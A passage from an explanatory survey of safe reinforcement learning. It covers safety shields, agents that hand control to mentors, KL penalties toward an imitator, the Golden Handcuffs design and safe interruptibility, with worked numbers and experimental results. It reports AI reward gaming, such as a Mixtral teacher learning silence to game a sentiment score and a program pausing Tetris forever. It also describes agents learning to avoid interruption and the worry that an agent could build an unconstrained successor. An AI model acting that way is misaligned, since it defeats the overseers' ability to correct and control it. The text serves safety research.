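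*On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* proposes a remedy called Two-Gate, which consists of two tests. The new class must lie inside a fixed family whose capacity is capped based on the amount of data. The agent's error on separate validation data must also fall by at least 2e + τ, where e is the largest likely gap between measured and true error for any rule in the family, and τ is a chosen margin. Measurement error can account for at most 2e of the drop, so the true error must have fallen by at least τ. This also limits the number of changes. If the error starts at 30%, the best rule in the family has an error of 10% and τ is two percentage points, the agent can accept at most ten changes.

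The early version included a small experiment in which a program kept raising the degree of a polynomial classifier trained on 150 noisy examples. The final test error was 40.9% when the program accepted every increase that didn't worsen its fit to the training data, and 35.0% with Two-Gate. The run without Two-Gate skipped both the validation test and the cap, so the comparison doesn't show how much the cap contributed.

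The agent must also be unable to weaken the gate. Either the gate stays fixed, or every change to it must preserve the same cap.

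## Blocking unsafe actions with a verified shield

REVEL, by Anderson and colleagues, left the neural network out of the proof and checked each action just before the agent took it. This kind of shield can work with any learning agent. It doesn't limit what the agent learns, but it needs a model of the world to determine which actions are safe.

### From a rule to a list of permitted actions

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) describes how to build a shield by solving a game. The designers first write down a property, such as "the drone never hits a building". They then model only the parts of the world relevant to that property, leaving out things like the temperature or the drone's destination. For the strictest kind of shield, the model lists every possible outcome of each action but not how likely each outcome is. The game treats the environment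 as an opponent that may pick the worst outcome every time.

A program then works backwards from the accidents. In Könighofer and colleagues' example, a drone can fly north or east, and the wind can turn either move into a northeast one. From a cell just west of a long building, both moves can end in the wall, so the cell is dangerous even though the drone hasn't hit anything. One cell further west, either move can take the drone into a dangerous cell, so that cell is dangerous too. The program continues until it finds no more dangerous cells. Every remaining cell has at least one action that leads only to remaining cells, and the shield permits only such actions. In the cliff example, the robot could step away from the edge on any square, so no square was dangerous and the shield was very simple, a ban on eleven moves.

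The shield can give the agent a list of permitted actions, or it can check the action the agent chooses and replace it if it is unsafe. If the shield replaces an action, the learning algorithm should credit the reward to the replacement. Otherwise, the agent may learn, for example, that flying at a wall is harmless. Algorithms that converge on an ordinary MDP still converge behind a fixed shield, because the shield and the environment together form another MDP.

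### A car that must be able to stop

A car's speed and position vary continuously, so a program can't list every state, but a formula can cover them all. Suppose the car must never hit a stationary obstacle d metres ahead. At speed v, with maximum braking B, it needs v²/(2B) metres to stop, so it is in a safe state as long as

d ≥ v²/(2B)

The controller makes a decision only once every T seconds, so each action must leave enough room to stop at the end of the cycle. Holding a steady speed uses up vT metres first, so the shield permits it only if

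d ≥ vT + v²/(2B)

Accelerating at rate A uses up more distance and also leaves the car going faster, so the condition is

d ≥ vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2B)

Suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), 52 metres from the obstacle, with braking B = 5 m/s², acceleration A = 2 m/s² and cycle time T = 0.5 s. If the car holds its speed, it travels 10 metres during the cycle and needs another 40 to stop. That is 50 metres in total, so the shield permits holding speed. If the car accelerates, it travels 10.25 metres during the cycle, reaches 21 m/s and needs another 44.1 metres to stop. That is 54.35 metres in total, so the shield blocks acceleration. If the car accelerated anyway, it would hit the obstacle at about 5 m/s, even with full braking from the next cycle on.

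If the car holds its speed, the gap half a second later is 42 metres, and of the three actions, only full braking is still permitted. Full braking is always permitted from a safe state, because it shortens the stopping distance by exactly as much as the car moves forward. The proof therefore has only three steps: the condition d ≥ v²/(2B) holds at the start, it rules out a collision, and every permitted action preserves it. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses the same acceleration rule for a train that must stop before the end of its permitted track.

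### Learning among verified actions

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (Fulton and Platzer, 2018) describes a method called justified speculative control. Before an agent starts learning, engineers prove that a controller with several permitted choices never violates the safety property. They write the proof in differential dynamic logic, which can describe software decisions and physical motion together. The proof doesn't show which permitted action is best, so the agent learns this. A tool derives two checks from the proof, which run while the agent acts. The controller monitor tests whether the verified controller permits an action in the current state. The model monitor tests whether the last movement matched the equations of motion used in the proof. For instance, a car that held a speed of 20 m/s for half a second should have moved 10 metres.

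As long as the last movement fits the model, the agent may choose only actions that the controller monitor permits. If the movement doesn't fit, the agent may choose any action. This removes the restriction when something has gone wrong, but the proof no longer justifies the restriction at that point, and keeping it might rule out the only action that would help.

The guarantee starts from a proved formula:

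init → [(ctrl; plant)*] safe

It means that if the system starts in a state described by *init*, it will be in a safe state however many times the controller acts (*ctrl*) and the physical system evolves (*plant*). Fulton and Platzer's theorem also assumes that the model is accurate, meaning that *plant* allows every outcome of a permitted action. Every state the agent reaches during learning is then safe, whichever learning algorithm it uses. The result also covers the final policy if the designers supply a fallback they know is safe.

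They tested the method with Q-learning on a simple cruise control task, in which a car follows another without hitting or losing it. After training, they ran each policy from 12,848 starting states, leaving out those from which a crash was unavoidable. In some runs, they gave the gap between the cars a 5% chance of shifting by two units, a disturbance the model didn't include.

| After 100,000 training steps | Crashed | Fell behind | Kept a steady distance |
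|---|---|---|---|
| With monitors, accurate model | 0 | 12,375 | 473 |
| Without monitors | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |
| With monitors, unmodelled shifts | 5 | 12,359 | 484 |
| Without monitors, unmodelled shifts | 10,561 | 2,242 | 45 |

The monitors prevented every crash when the model was accurate, but from 96% of the starting states the car still lost the vehicle it was following, which made it little use as cruise control. Ordinary Q-learning crashed from 82% of the starting states and had hardly learned the task either, so the experiment doesn't show how much the monitors would reduce a competent learner's performance.

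The few crashes in the third row happened outside the theorem's assumptions. Fulton and Platzer also tried rewarding the agent for returning to situations that fit the model. With a 50% chance of a shift, this reduced the number of crashing states from 41 to 34, but no proof covers this behaviour.

### Proving safety for several possible models

A shield can fail if its model has the wrong numbers or leaves something out. The braking formula above, for example, does not include pedestrians. A later paper, *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019), addresses this problem with verification-preserving model updates, which change a model and its safety proof together so that the new model also has a valid proof. One update adds a disturbance to the equations of motion, tightens the controller's conditions to match, and adjusts the proof. Another turns a stationary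 obstacle into one that moves in a circle.

Engineers can use these updates in advance to produce a set of candidate models. While the agent acts, the program permits only actions that are safe under every remaining candidate, and it discards a candidate when an observation contradicts it. Suppose the brakes slow the car at either 5 m/s², if the road is dry, or 4 m/s², if it is wet. At 20 m/s, the car needs 50 metres to stop on a wet road, so holding speed for another half second requires a gap of 60 metres. If the gap is 52 metres, the program permits only braking. After half a second of full braking, the speed is 17.5 m/s on a dry road and 18 m/s on a wet one, so the program can discard one candidate after a single speed reading.

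The agent provably stays safe throughout if one of the candidate models is accurate. In one version, the agent favours safe actions that help it tell the candidates apart. If such an action exists in every state, the probability that a wrong candidate remains tends to zero. On a cruise control task with an unknown error in the acceleration, this method had no crashes in 1,000 training episodes and collected more reward than justified speculative control, which had 204 crashes.

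If none of the candidates is accurate, the guarantee no longer holds, and the agent may have an accident before the observations reveal the problem. The basic algorithm may also discard every candidate, after which it permits all actions.

### Bounds that improve with measurement

A list of candidates is awkward when the unknown is a number that could take any value in a range. Feng and colleagues instead let an expert write a controller that depends on bounds, such as a train's minimum braking, and prove it safe for any correct bounds. The shield starts with cautious bounds and tightens them as measurements come in. For example, if a car's brakes are known to deliver at least 4 m/s², it has to keep 50 metres free at 20 m/s. Once measurements raise the lower bound to 4.8 m/s², about 42 metres are enough.

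Measurements are noisy, so any new bound may be wrong. The designers set an error budget, ε, for all the estimates together, as Wu and colleagues did. When the budget runs out, the shield keeps its current bounds. Feng and colleagues prove that the whole run is safe with probability at least 1 − ε, provided that the real system and its measurement noise match the specification. The agent may learn when to use the budget and how to weight the measurements, but it must decide both before seeing the measured values. Otherwise, it could select readings that happen to make a risky action look safe.

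In a simulated aircraft task, the agent has to avoid another plane that may or may not be following the standard avoidance rules. Without a shield, it crashed an average of 987 times during training and 25 times in testing, with a final return of 6.7. It never crashed with either the adaptive shield or a fixed shield that used cautious bounds, but its return was 6.6 with the adaptive shield and only 4.5 with the fixed one. In another task, a robot with a lamp had to find a bridge at night. The fixed shield prevented it from learning to cross, but with the adaptive shield it learned to follow the river with its lamp on until it found the bridge. Shielding added at most 15% to the training time. Most of the extra work falls to the expert, who has to write the model and complete the proofs.

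### Shields that repair their own rules

Sometimes no action satisfies all the rules. Könighofer and colleagues point out that no shield exists in that case, so designers have to relax the requirements if they can. Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025) automate this step in *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*.

One example is a pump in a mine. The pump must run when the water is high, and it must stay off when there is methane, because running it could cause an explosion. The original shield assumes that high water and methane never occur together. When they do, the program drops the assumption and checks whether the pump can still obey both rules. It can't, so the program weakens the first rule, and the pump now has to run when the water is high only if there is no methane.

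Georgescu and colleagues trained agents in a simulated mine where the two conditions never occurred together, then tested the agents where the conditions could. One fixed shield enforced both rules but allowed whatever action the agent chose when the rules conflicted. With this shield, the agent broke the repaired rules in every test episode and averaged a reward of −747. With the self-repairing shield, the agent obeyed them in every episode and averaged −765. A fixed controller built from the repaired rules, with no learning, also obeyed them but averaged −1,018.

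These scores measure compliance with the new rules, which allow the water to stay high while there is methane. Logic can show that the two rules conflict, but not which one should take priority. Georgescu and colleagues assumed that an explosion was the greater danger.

The other test used the video game Seaquest, in which a submarine rescues divers and has to surface before its oxygen runs out. The shield assumed that the submarine used one unit of oxygen per step, but in the test it used two once the level had fallen to 48 out of 64. The submarine ran out of oxygen in every episode with the original shield and in none with the self-repairing shield. Its average reward with the self-repairing shield was 59, compared with 225 in training. Starting the faster use at 48 was favourable because it left the submarine enough oxygen to adapt. If the change had come when the submarine was deep and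 had just enough oxygen to surface, no repair could have saved it, and the program would have had to weaken the rule against running out.

### When the risks are unknown

When every action carries some risk, a shield can permit those that keep the risk within a limit, but small risks add up over several steps. Könighofer and colleagues give an example with four steps, at each of which the agent can choose a safe action or one with a 10% chance of an accident. The limit for all four steps together is 10%. A shield that considers only future risk permits the dangerous action every time, because the agent could still choose the safe one from then on. An agent that takes the dangerous action all four times has a 34% chance of an accident.

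In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) avoid this with a shield that tracks how much of the risk allowance is left. Their shield also works when the exact probabilities are unknown. A program first takes samples from a simulator, up to 20,000 for each combination of state and action, and computes a range for each probability. The shield then uses the worst values in those ranges. If an action's risk could be from 10% to 30% and the limit is 20%, the shield blocks it.

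If all the ranges contain the true probabilities, every policy the shield permits stays within the limit. In the experiments, the ranges were computed so that all of them contain the true probabilities with 95% confidence. Under some technical conditions, the shield comes close to permitting every safe policy as the ranges narrow. With little or moderate data, shields based on single best estimates often let agents exceed the limit. Shields based on ranges kept agents within it, but the agents earned less reward until more data came in. On a slippery version of Pacman, the smallest samples were too small to build a shield that met the limit.

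*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that does not need the simulator. The model specifies which outcomes are possible, and the agent collects data on their probabilities while it learns its task. The program normally recomputes the shield every 1,000 episodes. The shield permits an action if the agent could then keep the risk over the next 100 steps to at most 5%. If no action qualifies, it permits the actions whose risk is within one percentage point of the lowest.

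The shield blocks actions that lack data, and the agent can't collect data on actions it never takes, so harmless actions may stay blocked permanently. To avoid this, Brorholt and colleagues let the agent ignore the shield on 5% of its steps and choose at random from all actions. As a result, they can't guarantee safety during training.

The results varied considerably between tasks. In one, the agent earns rewards for flying close to a gravity well. Without a shield, its final policy earned 30.4 points but crashed in 99.2% of episodes. With the learned shield, it crashed in 3.9% and earned 8.3 points. With a shield that had the true probabilities from the start, it crashed in 4.5% and earned 19.9 points, so the learned shield's unnecessary blocking reduced the agent's score by more than half. In an aircraft task, the final policy was unsafe in 8.3% of episodes, despite the 5% limit, and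 the shield mostly had to fall back on the least risky actions available. In a third task, the agent chose between two roads, each 100 steps long. When the shield checked 75 steps ahead or fewer, the agent took the more rewarding road and had an accident in 40.1% of episodes. When the shield checked 100 steps ahead, the agent took the safe road.

### Errors in perception

All these shields rely on sensor readings of the current state, so even a correct formula can give the wrong answer if the readings are wrong. Suppose the car's sensor reports a gap of 52 metres when the true gap is 47. The shield lets the car hold its speed, which leaves it 37 metres from the obstacle when it needs 40 to stop. If the designers know the sensor is never off by more than five metres, they can subtract five from every reading. The shield would then block holding speed at a reading of 52 even when the reading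 is right.

Cameras make shielding harder, because a shield can't apply a braking formula to raw pixels. *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (Hunt, Fulton and colleagues, 2021) uses a separate object detector to find the positions of safety-relevant objects. The shield uses these positions to check each action, while the policy learns from the full image. The proof assumes that the detector finds the objects correctly. A safety margin can cover an error of a few metres in an obstacle's position, but it doesn't help if the detector misses the obstacle.

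## Handing control to a mentor in unfamiliar situations

A shield blocks only the dangers that its designers put into the model. An agent without a good model has to learn what its actions do by trying them, and some mistakes are permanent. If the cliff robot's first fall had wrecked it, it could not have used what it learned. Designers can instead have the agent hand control to a mentor in unfamiliar situations. The agent must ask for help often enough to stay safe, but not so often that it stops being useful.

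### Why thorough exploration is dangerous

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, studied agents that are asymptotically optimal in every computable environment, meaning any world whose probabilities a computer program could calculate. Such worlds may change over time, never repeat a state or contain traps with no way out. An agent is asymptotically optimal if the value of its policy approaches that of the best policy as time goes to infinity. This standard compares the agent only with the best policy from its current position, so even an agent at the bottom of a pit counts as optimal if nothing it could do there would help.

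Even so, such an agent has to try everything. Suppose it takes a risky shortcut ten times and never again. Imagine a second world that has been identical to the real one so far, but where an eleventh attempt would bring maximum reward forever. A program could simulate this world too, so the agent must also become optimal there. It can't tell the two worlds apart without making the eleventh attempt, so it has to make it. The same argument applies to every later attempt. If each attempt has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 1,000 attempts is below 0.005%.

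The theorem covers any event, not just destruction. With probability 1, the agent either causes the event or eventually loses every recognizable opportunity to cause it. When the event is the agent's own destruction, Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation. They point out that even a pen gives a person the means of self-destruction, so an agent in the real world without such means could do very little.

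The proof assumes that the agent can't rule out any computable environment in advance, and that the real environment contains no "heaven", meaning a way to get almost maximal rewards forever. (An agent that found a heaven could stop exploring.) Three known agents of this kind try everything even without the second assumption. An interruptible universal agent, described later, also relies on never-ending exploration.

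The theorem does not apply to an agent that gives up the guarantee. AIXI, a theoretical agent that weighs all computable environments and maximizes expected reward, may stop exploring once the risk no longer seems worthwhile. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified version. One action always pays 1/2. The other pays nothing at first but may start to pay 1 at some unknown time. At the start, testing the second action once raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875, so the test is worthwhile. If a test at step 100 fails, the agent becomes 99% sure that the second action will never pay, and it takes the first from then on. That is sensible, but it means the agent will not find out if the second action starts to pay at step 200.

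Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves all exploration to a mentor and is more likely to hand over control when it expects to learn more. In the limit, it performs at least as well as the mentor, and its probability of handing over control falls to zero. The mentor has to avoid disasters but doesn't have to recognize when the agent is heading toward one. This matters because people may avoid a dangerous sequence of actions only because it is complicated and unfamiliar, and may not see the danger when a machine begins it.

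### Multiplying the chances of survival

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, examined when an agent can ask less and less often without causing irreparable harm. At each of T steps, the agent sees an input, such as a medical scan, and either acts or asks the mentor, who shows what they would do. The payoff μ is the chance of getting through that step without a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. The chance of getting through all the steps is the product

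μ₁ · μ₂ · … · μ_T

Even a 99.9% chance of avoiding catastrophe at each step leaves only a 37% chance of avoiding it over 1,000 steps. Plaut and colleagues therefore multiply these per-step chances together and define regret as the mentor's product minus the agent's. They want total regret to approach zero as the number of steps, T, grows. Most work on regret requires only that the average per step approach zero, which isn't enough here.

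The agent never sees the payoffs, because in practice people learn whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was. It has to apply what the mentor showed it to similar inputs. Plaut and colleagues assume that if the agent uses the mentor's action for one input on another, the payoff falls by at most a constant c times the distance between the two inputs. They call this assumption local generalization. For example, a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray will usually need the same treatment.

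Even with this assumption, asking rarely is not enough in general. Plaut and colleagues proved that if the share of steps on which an algorithm asks for help shrinks toward zero, its worst-case regret approaches 1, meaning the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided.

The construction divides the inputs, which range from 0 to 1, into many equal sections. In each section one of two actions is correct, and knowing which one doesn't help the agent in any other section. The wrong action is harmless at the edges of a section and slightly risky in the middle. With 10,000 sections, a million steps, 1,000 questions to the mentor and c = 1, each mistake carries at most a 1 in 20,000 risk of catastrophe. But the agent never asks about at least 9,000 of the sections, and there it can only guess. It makes about 450,000 mistakes with an average risk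 of 1 in 40,000, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000.

The construction works only because the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complex. Plaut and colleagues' positive result requires the agent to know a class of policies that contains the mentor's. If the inputs are not too concentrated on a few points, this class only needs a finite VC dimension, the measure of capacity that also determines whether a self-modifying agent can learn reliably. If an adversary can choose every input exactly, the class must have a finite Littlestone dimension, which is a stricter condition.

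The algorithm gives each candidate policy a weight. At random times it asks the mentor what to do and lowers the weight of every candidate that would have acted differently. Otherwise it picks a candidate at random according to the weights, takes the action that candidate proposes, and finds the most similar earlier input for which the mentor chose the same action. If that input is further from the current one than a set threshold, the agent asks the mentor for help instead of acting.

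The weights keep mistakes rare, and the threshold limits the harm from each one, since a mistake can lower the payoff by at most c times the threshold. If the threshold shrinks as T grows, both the total regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks the mentor approach zero. The agent is then nearly as safe as the mentor, so this guarantee is useful only if the mentor is safe.

### Earning rewards when there is no way back

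Most agents have to perform a task as well as avoid catastrophe. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to MDPs with rewards, infinitely many states, irreversible actions and no resets. In the paper's example, the agent must choose between two actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and it can't know which is which without help.

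In this extension, regret is the difference between the mentor's total reward and the agent's when both start from the same state and act separately. If the mentor reaches "Heaven" and the agent ends up in "Hell", the agent's regret is T − 1, almost the maximum. Many earlier guarantees, including asymptotic optimality, depend only on how well the agent acts from its current state. An agent in Hell meets that standard because no action there is better than any other.

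The proof reuses the algorithm for avoiding catastrophe. Because that algorithm never receives payoffs as input, its guarantee holds simultaneously for every payoff function that satisfies local generalization. These include functions that measure the agent's chance of moving to the kind of states the mentor would reach. Plaut and colleagues split the loss of reward into a part due to worse states and a part due to worse actions in the same states, and bounded both. The agent's regret in rewards is at most T + 1 times its total shortfall in payoffs, so the loss of reward per step approaches zero as that shortfall does.

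The price is a large number of questions. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the bounds on regret and on questions both grow as

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a state. Over a million steps, that comes to about 32,000 questions if n = 1, but 534,000 if n = 10 and 934,000 if n = 100. The agent has to cover the whole space of situations with examples, and the number of examples needed grows exponentially with n. Plaut and colleagues suggest that a set of demonstrations at the start could reduce it considerably. The algorithm also needs exact distances between states, which amounts to a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, and nobody has one.

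### Assuming the worst about anything new

An agent can also recognize novelty by considering many possible explanations of what it has seen, rather than by measuring distances. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that keeps a large set of world-models and updates the probability of each as evidence comes in. It takes enough of the most probable models to cover a share β of its belief, say 95%, and chooses the policy with the highest worst-case value across those models. It hands control to the mentor if every policy has a worst-case value of zero. It may also do so when a random draw from its beliefs suggests that the mentor would get much more reward.

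The safety proof reverses the argument about exploration, which relied on a world that turns into a heaven the next time the agent tries something. For any event E that has never happened, the proof uses a model that matches the real world until E happens and then gives zero reward forever. No evidence can count against this model before E occurs. If β is close enough to 1, the model probably stays in the set, so causing E has a worst-case value of zero, and the agent chooses something else or asks the mentor. The designers don't have to think of E, as long as the set of models is rich enough to include this one.

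So with high probability, the agent is never the first to cause E, although the mentor may be. In the limit, the agent also does at least as well as the mentor and stops asking for help. It can even do better than the mentor. In one example, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between heads, which gives a reward of 1, and tails, which gives 1/2. However pessimistic the agent is, it learns to choose heads more than half the time.

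### Why staying close to an imitator can fail

A common safeguard in training language models resembles a mentor but works differently. While the model learns to earn reward, developers penalize it for moving too far, as measured by KL divergence, from an earlier model that imitates human text. If the model always does something that the imitator would do with probability q, the divergence is ln(1/q), so a divergence budget of 10 lets the model always do something that the imitator would do about once in 22,000 times. If the imitator gave a harmful act a probability of exactly zero, no finite budget would allow it.

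Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, showed that this protection is weakest in new situations. An ideal Bayesian imitator can't determine how the person would react to something unprecedented, so it keeps many possibilities open and gives the most weight to simple ones. For every hypothesis about the person, there is another that makes the same predictions until some new event, then predicts that the person will maximize the agent's reward. If this switch adds 20 bits to the hypothesis, the new version starts with about a millionth of the original's weight and keeps that ratio until the event, because their predictions are identical until then. After the event, the agent can pursue reward for a one-off penalty of about ln(2²⁰) ≈ 14, even if the person would never behave like that.

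More training data hardly helps, because the complexity of the simplest event that has not happened yet grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

Cohen and colleagues trained a language model, Mixtral, to play a teacher in a conversation, with reward when a sentiment program scored the student's replies as positive. The original Mixtral model played the student and also served as the imitator. With a total budget of 20 per conversation, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then replied with nothing too, which the program scored as neutral, worth half the maximum reward. The agent used much of its budget on the first few silences, after which the imitator predicted more of them. With a budget of 10, the agent also moved towards silence, but less successfully. Another language model compared transcripts and judged the original model the better teacher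 in 89% of comparisons with the budget-20 agents and 85% with the budget-10 agents.

This supports the theory's claim that a small budget is enough to switch an imitator to simple, unhuman behaviour. The experiment didn't test the theorem's requirement that reward-maximizing behaviour be simple.

As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic imitator that asks for help. It gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible hypothesis about the person assigns to it. If one hypothesis gives "left" 70% and "right" 30%, and another gives them 60% and 40%, the imitator uses 60% and 30% and asks for help the remaining 10% of the time. As long as the true description of the person is among the plausible hypotheses, the imitator never overestimates how likely the person is to take an action. A limit on the agent's distance from this imitator is then at least as strict as the same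 limit on its distance from the real person. In theory, requests for help become rare, but Cohen and colleagues know of no practical way to build such an imitator. They also expect the restriction to hold back an agent that could otherwise far exceed human abilities.

### Golden Handcuffs

The most developed design of this kind appears in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, April 2026), which replaces Cohen and Hutter's worst case over many models with a simpler device. "Golden handcuffs" usually means pay so generous that an employee doesn't dare leave. Similarly, the agent earns rewards close to the best it can imagine, so it has little to gain and much to lose by trying anything new.

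The real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent believes that they could be as low as −L, where L is a large number. It never receives such a reward. Like AIXI, it weighs up all computable environments, with more weight on those that need shorter programs, and maximizes its expected reward. Its value is a weighted average of future rewards, so it always lies between −L and 1. If the agent gives probability p to receiving −L forever from now on, its value can be at most

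1 − (L + 1)p

A mentor takes over as soon as the agent's best available value is −1 or less. This happens at the latest when p reaches 2/(L + 1), which is 0.2% for L = 999 and two in a million for L = 999,999. A long record of rewards between 0 and 1 keeps p low in familiar situations, but p jumps after something unprecedented because the record is then a poor guide.

Such an agent would rarely explore, and it might never discover good strategies that its mentors know. To address this, a second rule applies whenever the agent is not already following a mentor: with probability η(t) at step t, it picks one at random and follows it for the next H(t) steps. Ebtekar and Cohen call this a rollout. A rollout has to last a while because the mentor's strategy may take time to produce rewards. Each mentor needs to know only one safe thing to do. When it isn't following a mentor, the agent takes the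 action with the highest expected reward.

### How well the agent does, and how slowly it gets there

For their theorem on capability, Ebtekar and Cohen set

η(t) = t^(−1/3) and H(t) = ln t / (6(1 − γ))

where γ is the discount factor. At each step, they compare the agent's value with that of its best mentor, leaving out mentors that the agent hardly ever picks. For any ε above zero, the expected number of steps among the first T at which the agent falls short by ε or more grows more slowly than T^(2/3 + ε). The share of such steps therefore approaches zero. Cohen and Hutter had proved only that their agent catches up with a single mentor eventually, without any rate.

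The schedule leaves the mentors in charge for a very long time. At step t, the agent acts for itself for about 1/η(t) steps between rollouts, and each rollout lasts H(t) steps. The mentors' share of the steps is therefore roughly

H(t) / (H(t) + 1/η(t))

With γ = 0.99, the formulas give these figures:

| Step t | Agent's own steps between rollouts | Steps per rollout | Mentors' share |
|---|---|---|---|
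| 10⁶ | 100 | 230 | 70% |
| 10⁹ | 1,000 | 345 | 26% |
| 10¹² | 10,000 | 461 | 4% |

At one step per second, the agent would reach the first row after 12 days, the second after 32 years and the third after about 32,000 years. A faster agent would get there sooner, but a human mentor couldn't keep up. A shorter planning horizon lowers the mentor's share, to 19% at step 10⁶ with γ = 0.9, but the agent then gives much less weight to the distant future.

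The calculation leaves out steps on which a mentor takes over because the value has fallen to −1. Their expected number over the agent's whole life is finite, at most

L/(1 − γ) · ln(1/w)

where w is the weight that the agent initially gives to the true environment. With L = 999, γ = 0.99 and an environment that takes 100 bits to describe, the limit is about 7 million steps.

The constants in the capability theorem are much less favourable. The theorem limits the sum of the squared shortfalls over T steps, but that sum can never exceed T anyway. With the same numbers and a single mentor, one term of the limit is already about 2.8 × 10⁸ · T^(2/3). This term drops below T only after about 2 × 10²⁵ steps, so until then the theorem rules nothing out. An actual agent might learn far faster than this worst-case bound guarantees.

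The theorem also has the gap that Plaut and colleagues criticize in earlier work. It compares the agent with a mentor who takes over from the agent's current history, so an agent that has already ruined its prospects has no shortfall if the mentor could do no better from there. Protection against ruin therefore has to come from the safety result.

### Events the agent will not cause first

The safety result concerns any event E that a program could detect from the agent's history and latest action. K(E) is the length in bits of the shortest program that can do this, so it is small for events that are easy to describe exactly. C is a constant that depends on neither E nor L. If

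L ≥ 2^(K(E) + C)

the agent's own reward-maximizing policy never causes E until one of the mentors has done so. If no mentor ever causes E, it never happens.

The proof uses the imaginary world from Cohen and Hutter's argument but adds a loss. A short program that detects E can be turned into a model that follows the real world until E occurs and then gives −L forever. Since the model needs only about K(E) additional bits, it keeps a share of roughly 2^(−K(E)) of the agent's belief, and nothing before E can reduce that share. If L is large enough, even this small probability of losing it lowers the value to −1. The agent then either avoids the action or has already handed control to a mentor.

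The program that detects E has to be short, but nobody needs to write it or know what E is. Each additional bit doubles the required L. If K(E) + C is 100 bits, L must be at least 1.3 × 10³⁰. If it is 1,000 bits, the equivalent of 125 characters of text, L must be more than 10³⁰¹. A program that could tell whether an action will cause a serious accident would probably be much longer than 1,000 bits. L also appears squared and cubed in the capability bound, so protecting against more complicated events weakens the performance guarantee.

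The restriction still applies after a mentor has caused E. For the agent to cause the n-th occurrence, n · log²(n + 1) must be greater than L / 2^(K(E) + C), with the logarithm in base 2. If L is 1,000 times the minimum, 2^(K(E) + C), the agent's own policy can't cause E until E has already happened 36 times.

This bound is tighter than Cohen and Hutter's, which also depends on how complicated the environment is. If the mentors follow short programs, E can be "an action that no mentor would ever take", and with a large enough L, the agent never takes such an action.

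### What Golden Handcuffs can't do

No computer can run this agent, because nothing can calculate exact expectations over all computable environments. Ebtekar and Cohen mention a version that guards only against events a program can detect quickly, but it would still be very slow. They hope that neural networks, which also seem to favour simple explanations, could approximate the design. They have not tested the design, so nobody knows whether any value of L makes an agent both safe and useful on a realistic task.

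The agent also can't distinguish good novelty from bad. It will avoid a cure that no mentor could have found, just as it avoids an unprecedented disaster, if the two are equally simple to describe. More capable or more adventurous mentors would widen what the agent may do, but someone would first have to establish that they are safe. The guarantee assumes that the mentors never cause the bad event, even when they take over in a situation that the agent or another mentor has created.

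The agent plans as if it would never have to yield to a mentor. This resembles shutdown designs that face the "play dead" objection, though Ebtekar and Cohen expect a trigger inside the agent to be more robust. They are more concerned that the agent might build a successor without the same constraints. A mentor could then take control of the original agent and still be unable to stop the successor.

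## How Orseau and Armstrong define safe interruptibility

Agents that ask a mentor for help use their own rule to decide when to hand over control. People also need to take control when the agent hasn't asked, and an agent that is still learning may learn unintended lessons from these interruptions. In the 2016 paper *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Laurent Orseau of Google DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute made precise the idea that an agent should not learn from being interrupted.

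### A robot that learns to stay indoors

Their example is a warehouse robot that can either sort boxes inside or go outside and carry boxes in. Carrying is more important, so the robot gets a reward of 1 for it and 0.6 for sorting. But it rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to shut the robot down quickly and carry it back inside, and the robot gets no reward. These shutdowns lower the average reward it records for going outside, so it has more reason to stay in and sort boxes.

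Orseau and Armstrong assume that the designers have written a correct reward function. This separates their problem from the better-known one of badly designed rewards, which they illustrate with a program that learned to pause Tetris forever to avoid losing. The warehouse robot's rewards rank the two jobs correctly, but human interventions bias the robot because it treats them as part of its task.

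The paper's press release, also titled *Safely Interruptible Agents*, gives another example, a Mars rover that engineers train on Earth. Whenever the rover leaves the test area, they shut it down and return it to its starting point. Nobody can do this on Mars, so the rover shouldn't learn to account for these interruptions in its plans.

*Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias*, a note that Orseau and Armstrong refer to, shows how deleting every interrupted episode from the training data can fail to remove the bias that interruptions cause. An agent chooses between action a, worth 1/3 on average, and action b, worth 1/2. (These values leave out discounting, which affects both equally.) Action a can turn out well or badly, and the operators interrupt the agent every time it turns out badly. If they delete those episodes, only the good outcomes of a remain in the data, and they average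 2/3. The agent then prefers a, even though a is the worse action and the one that gets it interrupted.

Armstrong had earlier proposed paying the agent a compensatory reward for an interruption. In the 2016 paper, he and Orseau took a different approach.

### Interruption as a policy

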